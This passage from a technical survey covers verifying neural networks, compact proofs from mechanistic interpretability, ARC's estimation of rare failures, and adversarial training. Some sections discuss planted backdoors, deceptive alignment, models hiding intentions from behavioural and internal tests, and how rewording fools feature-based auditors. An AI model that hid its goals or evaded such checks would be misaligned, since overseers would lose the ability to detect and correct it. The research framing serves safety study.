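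The max network from earlier sections shows how large the saving could be. Suppose a network has 200 inputs between 0 and 1, takes the larger number in each of 100 separate pairs, and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \max(x_{2i-1}, x_{2i})$$

Suppose a network adds up the maxima of 100 separate pairs of inputs, and each maximum is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 100. Computing each maximum takes one unstable neuron, and the triangle relaxation bounds each maximum by 1.5, so the first bound on the output is 150. Splitting a neuron lowers this bound by 0.5 in both resulting cases. To prove that the output stays below 101, a verifier that works this way must split 99 neurons along every path, which produces $2^{99}$ cases, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Someone who knows how the network is built can instead check two cases for each pair, or 200 in all. A more sophisticated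 verifier could recognise a structure this simple, but the hope is that trained networks contain structure that people can find and general-purpose tools cannot.

### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this hope on a very small transformer with one layer, one attention head and no ReLUs. Its task is to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy over all the sequences.

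The team examined one copy closely and found that it works in two steps. It gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Leaving out some small effects, its list of scores for the 64 possible answers is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i V_{t_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{a(t_j)}}$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$th number, $a(t)$ is its attention score and $V_t$ is the list of scores that the number $t$ contributes. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the sequence 10, 50, 20, 48, the 50 receives about 92% of the attention. If the other three numbers are all 49, it receives only 53%, so the hard sequences are those with close rivals.

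The copying step works because the largest entry in $V_t$ is usually the one for $t$ itself. It fails for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter. Measurements on the other 150 copies fitted the same description.

### From the explanation to a proof

Each proof consists of a program $C$, which computes a number from the network's weights, and a theorem about that program:

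$$C(M) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this design}$$

Running $C$ on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Almost all of the proof's length is the record of that run, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations. The explanation guides the choice of $C$, but the theorem does not assume it is correct, so a bad explanation leads to a low bound but cannot make the bound false.

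The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations.

A second proof, called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values, checks far fewer cases. Attention computes a weighted average, which is most extreme when the weight falls on the most extreme items. The proof uses this to show that, once the largest number and the last number are fixed, the worst choice for the remaining positions is several copies of one number. For example, if the network is right on 17, 50, 17, 48 and on 3, 50, 3, 48, with the first three numbers of each in the worst possible order, it is also right on 17, 50, 3, 48.

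This lets the program count correct sequences in bulk. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 48, and exactly one of the first three positions holds a 50. The other two hold smaller numbers, which allows $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ sequences. The program tests each of the 50 smaller values once. If 45 of them pass, it counts $3 \times 45^2 = 6{,}075$ sequences as correct and treats the rest as errors. The proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

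To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, shorter proofs must use the fact that larger numbers receive more attention. Numbers well below the largest receive so little attention that the program can assume a single worst-case contribution for all of them. It does not certify sequences in which another number is closer to the largest, which excludes about 6.9% of all sequences in the copy that the team examined.

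These sub-cubic proofs also require knowing which variables each quantity depends on. Suppose a proof must bound the sum of $f = y$ and $g = -y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but minimizing each term separately gives −10, because the two minima use different values of $y$. If the proof first moves the part of $f$ that depends on $y$ into $g$, it gets the exact answer. This rearrangement raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

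| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, attention error bounded without multiplying matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The figures are averages over the 151 copies. The last three proofs replace the 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a much simpler one, in which the score depends almost entirely on the number being attended to, and then bound the error. They use more of the explanation but require no less computation overall at this size. Nor would they in larger networks of this design, because every version still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. The team knew that the network copies, but did not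 understand how its matrices do this well enough to shorten this part of the proof.

The advantage over brute force grows rapidly with input length. Gross and colleagues reused their proofs on networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For these networks, the accuracies in the second column are estimates from samples.

| Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic guarantee | Sub-cubic guarantee |
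|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | $1 \times 10^{14}$ | 34 million | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 99.90% | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 67 million | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.88% | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | 270 million | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | $4 \times 10^{44}$ | 540 million | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Brute force on 20 numbers would take about $10^{21}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes, so understanding the mechanism makes a proof feasible, at least for this toy task.

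### An average over a finite list

These proofs differ from local robustness guarantees because they bound average accuracy over a finite list of inputs and involve no perturbation set. A guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, any of which an opponent could try to find. Some errors do occur, since an actual accuracy of 99.92% means about 13,000 wrong sequences.

The programs provide some worst-case information because they check the sequences in groups. When a group passes, the network is right on every sequence in it. Gross and colleagues point out that this lets them bound accuracy for any other distribution over the same inputs. However, the bound would be zero if an opponent chose sequences only from groups that failed. A proof of this kind would rule out every failure only if its bound reached 100%, which is impossible for a network that makes any mistakes.

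### Do better explanations give tighter bounds?

If the method rewards understanding, a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound at the same proof length. Gross and colleagues tested this with the simplified attention table. They measured how closely each network's real table matched a simple one by dividing its largest singular value by the second largest. A high ratio $r$ means that one simple pattern accounts for nearly everything in the table. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted share of the true accuracy that the proof could guarantee was

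$$0.44 + 0.0002\,r$$

so raising the ratio from 500 to 750 raises the guaranteed share from 54% to 59%. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation among networks in this experiment, and for between 22% and 42% with longer inputs or more possible values. This supports the link between faithfulness and tightness, but other things clearly matter too.

Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the explanation give looser bounds, as the first table shows. These proofs are shorter because they replace more of the network with a simplified description, but each replacement loses some detail. The team therefore judges an explanation by both the length and the tightness of its proof.

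### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of the network that remains after the explanation. It may look like noise and have little effect, but a proof has to assume that all the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose an explanation describes each of ten layers with an error of at most 0.01, and each layer can at most double any error that reaches it. The bound on the error after layer $l$ is then

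$$e_l \le 2e_{l-1} + 0.01$$

which reaches $0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 10.23$ after ten layers. If the layers actually leave the size of earlier errors unchanged, and the errors point in unrelated directions, the true total will be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10}$, or 0.03. With a margin of 1 the network is perfectly safe, but the proof establishes nothing.

Gross and colleagues met this problem within a single layer. The attention table is the product of four matrices. The team removed the patterns they could explain, and what remained of each matrix looked like noise. In the copy they examined, the product of these remainders changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the noise is harmless. But computing the 1.85 bound requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. The table compares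 this bound with looser ones on the same quantity. The last column divides each bound by 7 to show roughly how far apart two numbers must be for the proof to establish that the larger one gets more attention.

| Method | Bound on the error | Gap needed between two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and read off the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out and use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
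| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Combine the largest differences matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is quick to compute, but the resulting bound is useless because no two numbers in the task differ by more than 63. The bound of 43 has the same weakness as the layer-by-layer Lipschitz estimates in the previous section.

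For this copy, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of 63.5% when it multiplied out some of the matrices to bound this error, but only 29.3% when it used the looser bound of 97. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and that researchers may have to replace proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

### From toy tasks to a language model

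Later work applied compact proofs to other mathematical tasks. Yip and colleagues (2024) studied modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. This supports the link more strongly than the correlation among the 151 copies does, because it compares different explanations directly.

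For each of these tasks, someone had to find an explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this, using a language model named TinyStories-Instruct-33M that writes simple children's stories. The explanation comes from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's internal values at many layers from one list of features. Ideally, people can interpret each feature. The proof bounds the difference between the real values and the reconstruction one layer at a time:

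$$e_l \le K_l\, e_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

Here $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $\eta_l$ is the new error at that layer. The bound has the same form as the one in the ten-layer example and fails in the same way. It is informative within a single ReLU layer, but the errors are too large to prove anything about the full model.

Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. If one feature contributes 1 to a neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. An explanation that treats the features separately gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total contribution on average.

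The team then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% when they accepted a 25% higher reconstruction error. The trade-off was similar in TinyStories-124M, the largest model of that family, and across Pythia language models of very different sizes. The penalty changes the explanation to make it easier to bound, much as certified training changes a network so that a verifier can bound it. However, the bound for the full model is still vacuous.

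### Finding an explanation and trusting it

Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour when the other components are held at fixed values. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) concluded that finding circuits is computationally hard. Even checking a circuit can be as hard as ordinary verification. The smallest possible circuit contains no components and always gives the same output. Proving that it matches a ReLU network to within $\delta$ throughout a box of inputs means proving that the network's output stays within $\delta$ of a constant, which is a standard verification problem. Searching for a circuit adds another difficulty, since 100 components have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

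Supporters can answer that even if an explanation is hard to find, it has to be found only once. The explanation of one max-finding network worked for 150 others, and the team could reuse the same proofs for longer inputs. Trained networks may also be much easier to explain than the worst ones. But an explanation cannot help with the robust networks mentioned earlier that probably have no short proof.

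Another objection is that several explanations can fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network that illustrates this. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components this way, and its output always equals $x_2$. The component $v_1$ alone reproduces this output by copying $x_2$. The components $v_2$ and $v_4$ together also reproduce it, but they mix in $x_1$ and then remove it, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither contains a part that could be left out. The same is true of three other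 pairs.

The problem also occurs in practice. Two teams gave contradictory explanations of the same model, which was trained on a group operation. Wu and colleagues pointed out the conflict, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between such explanations, and they consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi had earlier contributed a proof to the paper by Gross and colleagues.

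When several explanations fit a network, someone who wants only a guarantee can use any that leads to a short proof with a good bound. The choice matters more when people use an explanation to predict behaviour on inputs the proof doesn't cover, since explanations that agree on the covered inputs may disagree elsewhere.

Explanations without a proof are less secure, because people usually test them on ordinary data. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* examines features in language models from five families. Researchers usually read these features from a replacement network, a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. In one example, a request's strongest features concern growing a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block it. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

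With one kind of replacement network in GPT-2, swapping a single word for a synonym left about 8 of the 20 strongest features unchanged in the worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. With another kind, the numbers were about 16 and 11. The replacement network does not cause all of this instability, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-synonym tests. But an auditor who sees only the features cannot tell whether the model's behavior has changed or the explanation has failed.

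### Using verifiers to certify explanations

Verifiers offer a way to close this gap. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit $C$ to match the full network $G$ throughout a region $Z$ around some chosen inputs:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. Their basic search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network.

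The table compares this search with the usual method, which tests each removal on sampled inputs. The components are neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The robust share is the percentage of circuits that match the network throughout the region.

| Dataset | Size, sampled | Robust share, sampled | Size, certified | Robust share, certified | Time, certified |
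|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere near inputs on which they had seemed correct. The certified circuits had only one to three more components on average, but finding them took minutes instead of less than a second.

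The values assigned to the removed components also matter. Researchers often set them to zero or to their average. Hadad and colleagues also ran a search that requires the circuit to work for any values those components could take on inputs in the region. On CIFAR-10, only 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages met this standard. The certified search took about 90 minutes per circuit and produced circuits of almost the same size.

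A certified circuit isn't necessarily unique or as small as possible. In the toy network, the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails if it loses any one component, but $v_1$ works on its own. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the inputs and replacement values, adding components to a valid circuit never breaks it. Under those conditions, a single pass of their search finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. Finding the smallest circuit still requires much more computation.

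In this work, interpretability depends on verification, although the original hope was that it would make verification easier. The verifier has to analyse the full network together with a copy of the circuit, which is harder than analysing the network alone. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by what verifiers can handle.

A certified circuit could still help with later proofs. If each of its scores is within $\delta$ of the network's, the two margins differ by at most $2\delta$, so a proof that the circuit's margin exceeds $2\delta$ also proves that the network is robust. For a single property this saves no time, because certifying the circuit already required an analysis of the full network. It might save time when checking many properties over the same region.

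The same dependence limits what researchers can prove about explanations of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a verifier to bound the gap between a layer of GPT-2 and its replacement network, but only one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet propagate a set of inputs through the whole model, so the method builds a separate set at each layer from the values that altered sentences produce there. In later layers the gap becomes too large for the features to mean much, and attacks confirm that the gap itself is large, not just the bound. Training the replacement network with the verifier's bound as part of the loss reduced the proven gap at one layer by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee survival under a change of wording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

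## Estimating rare failures instead of excluding them

In the ten-layer example from the previous section, a proof had to allow for an error of 10.23, although the actual error would be about 0.03. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, think that proof is too strict a standard. They want to use a network's weights to estimate how often it fails, and accept that such an estimate can be wrong.

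### Arguments from presumed independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default rule. If nobody knows how two events $A$ and $B$ are related, treat them as independent:

$$P(A \wedge B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

The paper's main example of a heuristic argument concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can easily estimate how many there are below a million. There are 78,498 primes in that range, so a random number $x$ in it is prime with probability 0.0785. If $x + 2$ is independently prime with the same probability, there should be about $0.0785^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000$ pairs, or 6,162. Anyone who later finds a connection between $x$ being prime and $x + 2$ being prime can revise the estimate.

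The events "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" are connected. A prime above 2 is odd, so $x + 2$ is odd too and is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, neither would be a multiple of 3 for $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$ of all $x$. The actual fraction is $1/3$, because $x$ must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This lowers the estimate by a quarter, and larger primes give smaller corrections.

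| Connections taken into account | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| Division by 2 | 12,324 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Division by every prime | 8,136 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, although the final estimate is very good. Christiano and colleagues expect valid corrections to do this sometimes in any method of this kind.

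Missing a connection can also make the estimate badly wrong. For consecutive numbers $x$ and $x+1$, the default rule again predicts 6,162 pairs of primes below a million, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even. The rule would even assign a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account only for chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

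They want a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, even when a verifier might return "unknown". Taking the midpoint of the proven bounds can give inconsistent estimates. If all anyone can prove is that $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, this rule estimates $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ as 1/2 each. These estimates add up to 2, although exactly one of the four products is 1 and the others are 0. The paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates and that proofs count as arguments. Its authors knew of no estimator with all six.

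### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how such reasoning could help with neural networks. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas seeing one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone has to examine the network to find out which case applies.

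Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To measure the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one occurrence of any of these tokens.

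Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, which makes the rare output more common, and corrects for the change:

$$P_{x \sim p}(\text{rare output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{rare output}]\right]$$

For example, the output might occur only when each of five positions in the text holds a particular token, which happens with probability 1/50 at each position. If $q$ raises that probability to 1/2, one sample in 32 produces the output. Each such sample has weight $(1/25)^5$, so the average is $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$, the correct value. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One uses gradients to choose likelier tokens for each position separately. The other moves between whole inputs by replacing one token at a time, a technique they adapted from a method for jailbreaking language models.

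Activation extrapolation can estimate an output's probability without finding any input that triggers it. Its better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the network's activations, its internal values, just before the last layer. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records would yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these in which the target token ranks first. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

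Both versions of importance sampling did better than QLD, and all three beat ordinary sampling. The version that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that searches whole inputs did best on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there.

This ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

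$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

In the original study, the loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many estimates were zero, the researchers first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They reran the test with a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, while QLD tended to overestimate.

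Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. If six successive stages each have a probability of 1/10 given the one before, the event has a probability of one in a million. The method works on activations and assumes a formula for their distribution. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better. Some of the method's worst underestimates arose because the assumed formula did not fit the extremes of the real distribution. Underestimates are the dangerous mistake for safety, so a method that tends to overestimate may well be preferable.

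### What a low estimate protects against

Activation extrapolation did worse in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but they remain interested in it because developers could train a network to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which is adversarial training. A method that needs no examples could also reduce failures that nobody can find. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 produce a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, $2^{-256}$.

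A failure probability, however low, depends on the distribution of inputs. If conditions change so that no input becomes more than $k$ times as likely as before, the probability of failure grows by at most a factor of $k$. Even with $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, an estimate of $10^{-18}$ would rise to at most $10^{-12}$. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can choose the input. For example, only a valid digital signature can trigger the planted backdoor described earlier. Random inputs almost never contain one, so an estimate close to zero would be correct, but the holder of the key can cause a failure at will. To exclude every failure, the probability must be lower than that of the least likely single input, which is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for uniformly random 100-bit inputs.

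Wu and Hilton also suggest using such estimates to address deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. The distribution would be wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment. A model could produce ordinary bad outputs by accident on such a wide distribution, so catastrophe would have to be defined very narrowly to exclude them.

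### Beating sampling by reading the weights

Since 2025, ARC has aimed to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling could with the same computation. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that, for every network, some explanation of roughly the network's size would let a program do as well in the same time, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The program has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for a single question could contain the answer. Unlike the compact proofs in the previous section, this approach doesn't need an explanation that people can understand.

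The program must also be "mechanistic", which ARC defines only loosely. It may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. For example, a default argument might predict an average output of 0 for a network with 20-bit inputs. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs examined, sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would estimate $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001. That would be badly wrong if the output were always 1, though ARC believes that a short explanation would then exist. The rule is meant for systems that may behave well only when someone tests them.

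*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for networks of fully connected layers (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method passes a summary of the distribution of activations from layer to layer instead of passing individual inputs. The summary consists of cumulants, which include means, variances, covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution.

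A small example shows why the higher terms matter for rare events. Each of 100 ReLUs receives an independent standard normal input, and their outputs are added with a weight of 0.1 for half of them and −0.1 for the rest. The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.584. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation exceeds 3 with a probability of 1.4 in ten million. Including the fourth-order term raises the estimate to 2.3 in ten million, close to the true value of about 2.4, without sampling.

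On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small. For estimating average outputs, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, at any fixed depth, their method outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough.

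These networks are untrained, and the guarantees hold on average over random weights. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. AIcrowd, ARC's partner in a 2026 contest to improve these methods, calls trained networks "remarkably hard". Training creates correlations between weights, which a default assumption of independence misses.

Reading a finished network may not be enough to find its rare failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal view by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible, one that would rewrite a program so that no efficient reader could learn more from the code than from running it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. The researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial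 problem of this type, and would regard continued failure to do so as a serious warning.

### Letting the adversary choose activations

Access to a network's internals can also make an adversary stronger. Christiano suggested letting the adversary alter activations directly, and in 2019 Evan Hubinger developed this idea under the name relaxed adversarial training.

Split the network at some layer, so that $h$ turns an input into activations and $g$ turns those activations into an output. Let $X$ be the set of inputs, let $S$ be any set of activations that contains $h(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$, and let $L$ measure how bad an output is. Then

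$$\max_{x \in X} L\big(g(h(x))\big) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} L\big(g(a)\big)$$

Every input leads to some point in $S$, so if no point in $S$ causes a failure, no input does either.

Letting an adversary control activations, not just inputs, can make failures much easier to find. In the simplest planted backdoor, one internal value might record whether the input contains a valid signature. An adversary limited to inputs would have to forge a signature, but one that controls activations can switch that value on and observe the changed answer.

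This approach produces false alarms. In the max network, $f = x_2 + c$, an adversary that sets $x_2$ and $c$ separately can reach 2, the same impossible output that interval bounds allow. Christiano wanted the adversary to be able to cause every failure that could arise naturally, but warned that too much power would let it cause a catastrophe trivially. Nobody has a general way to decide how much power the adversary should have over a large model.

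Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures, trains a model on harmful changes to its activations. As Wu and Hilton note, it can work even where harmful inputs are hard to find. But a search limited to small changes around the activations seen in training covers only some of the activations that other inputs could produce. To cover every input within $\epsilon$ of a training example, the search must allow changes at least as large as any these inputs can cause. If the map $h$ from inputs to activations has a Lipschitz constant $K$, a distance of $K\epsilon$ is always enough, but it may include many activations that no input can produce.

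Even with a suitable $S$, training against the points a search finds gives no proof, because a search through activations can miss the worst point, just as a search through inputs can. The worst loss the search finds may even be lower than the worst loss on real inputs. A convex relaxation also enlarges the set, but its solver can prove that no point in the larger set is worse than the one it found.

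### Whether looking inside can give assurance

Christiano is hopeful about transparency because he argues that a malign failure, in which a network competently pursues a wrong goal, takes skill that must come from parts of the network that were active in training. Gradient descent does not improve the other parts. For example, if a ReLU stays off on every training input throughout training, the gradient for the weights leading into it is always zero. Its behavior on other inputs then depends on its random initial weights, and units like this are unlikely to combine to produce a clever plan. Researchers might therefore find the parts responsible for a malign failure by studying the network on its training data, without having to guess the input that triggers the failure.

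He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Behavioural tests might show that the humans always cooperate, but looking inside their heads might reveal that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape.

The argument is more useful for finding the skill behind a failure than for finding what triggers it. For example, a planning component may be active throughout training and take its goal from a second component, which may accidentally supply a different goal on an unfamiliar input. Studying the training data would reveal the planner, but every capable system has something similar, and the bad goal might never have appeared in that data.

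Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that transparency seems to add safety without guaranteeing anything, because nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. He also thought that focusing on the training data assumed a system would not generalize well beyond it. Christiano replied that he assumed only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, and Shah accepted this. The first objection still stands, and Christiano warned that repeatedly training away the failures people can see might leave only the incomprehensible ones.

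A version of the objection applies to ARC's plan. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one critic pointed out that an explanation of a network would have to cover scheming even if scheming made no difference to performance in training, without wasting space on the many other things that make no difference. A participant who had recently returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier.

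Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas people now discover each one by trial. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. A summary of his reasons lists errors in the methods, the lack of a known truth to compare them with, and the difficulty of proving that deception is absent. An interpretability tool may find a deceptive mechanism that people can then investigate, but it may also miss one that is there.

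Nanda does not conclude that the work is useless. He thinks testing behaviour from outside is just as limited, since a capable system could learn to pass the tests. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and didn't expect any other method to. He recommends combining several imperfect checks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he described his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards methods that it can test on practical tasks.

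Combining checks helps less when they miss the same models. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal test each miss 10% of deceptive models. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if the same models fool both. A model that hides its intentions from both tests would create this correlation, and developers could not rule it out by counting how many ordinary models each test catches.

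## Whether every input can be certified without losing accuracy

Researchers use estimates and combined checks because proofs cover too few inputs. Even a perfect verifier would leave some inputs uncertified, because a classifier's output must change somewhere on the line between two inputs that it classifies differently, and no certificate can exist at that point.

The same reasoning applies to text if the perturbation set allows a single-character edit. A series of such edits can turn any text into any other, so if the two texts receive different answers, the answer must change at one of those edits. Neither the text before that edit nor the text after it can have a certificate.

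Two certified inputs with different answers must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Otherwise their midpoint would belong to both perturbation sets, and the network would have to give it two answers. So every boundary between answers lies in a strip about $2\epsilon$ wide where no input can be certified.

### Abstaining near the boundary

One option is to let the classifier decline to answer in that strip. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an answer, $\bot$, meaning "cannot certify". It calls a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other, both receive the same answer or at least one receives $\bot$. A useful classifier can satisfy this condition, although it can't be locally robust everywhere.

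Their networks compute $\bot$ as one more score. If $y_j$ is the leading score and $K_i$ bounds how fast score $i$ can change with distance, then

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \neq j}\left\{y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\right\}$$

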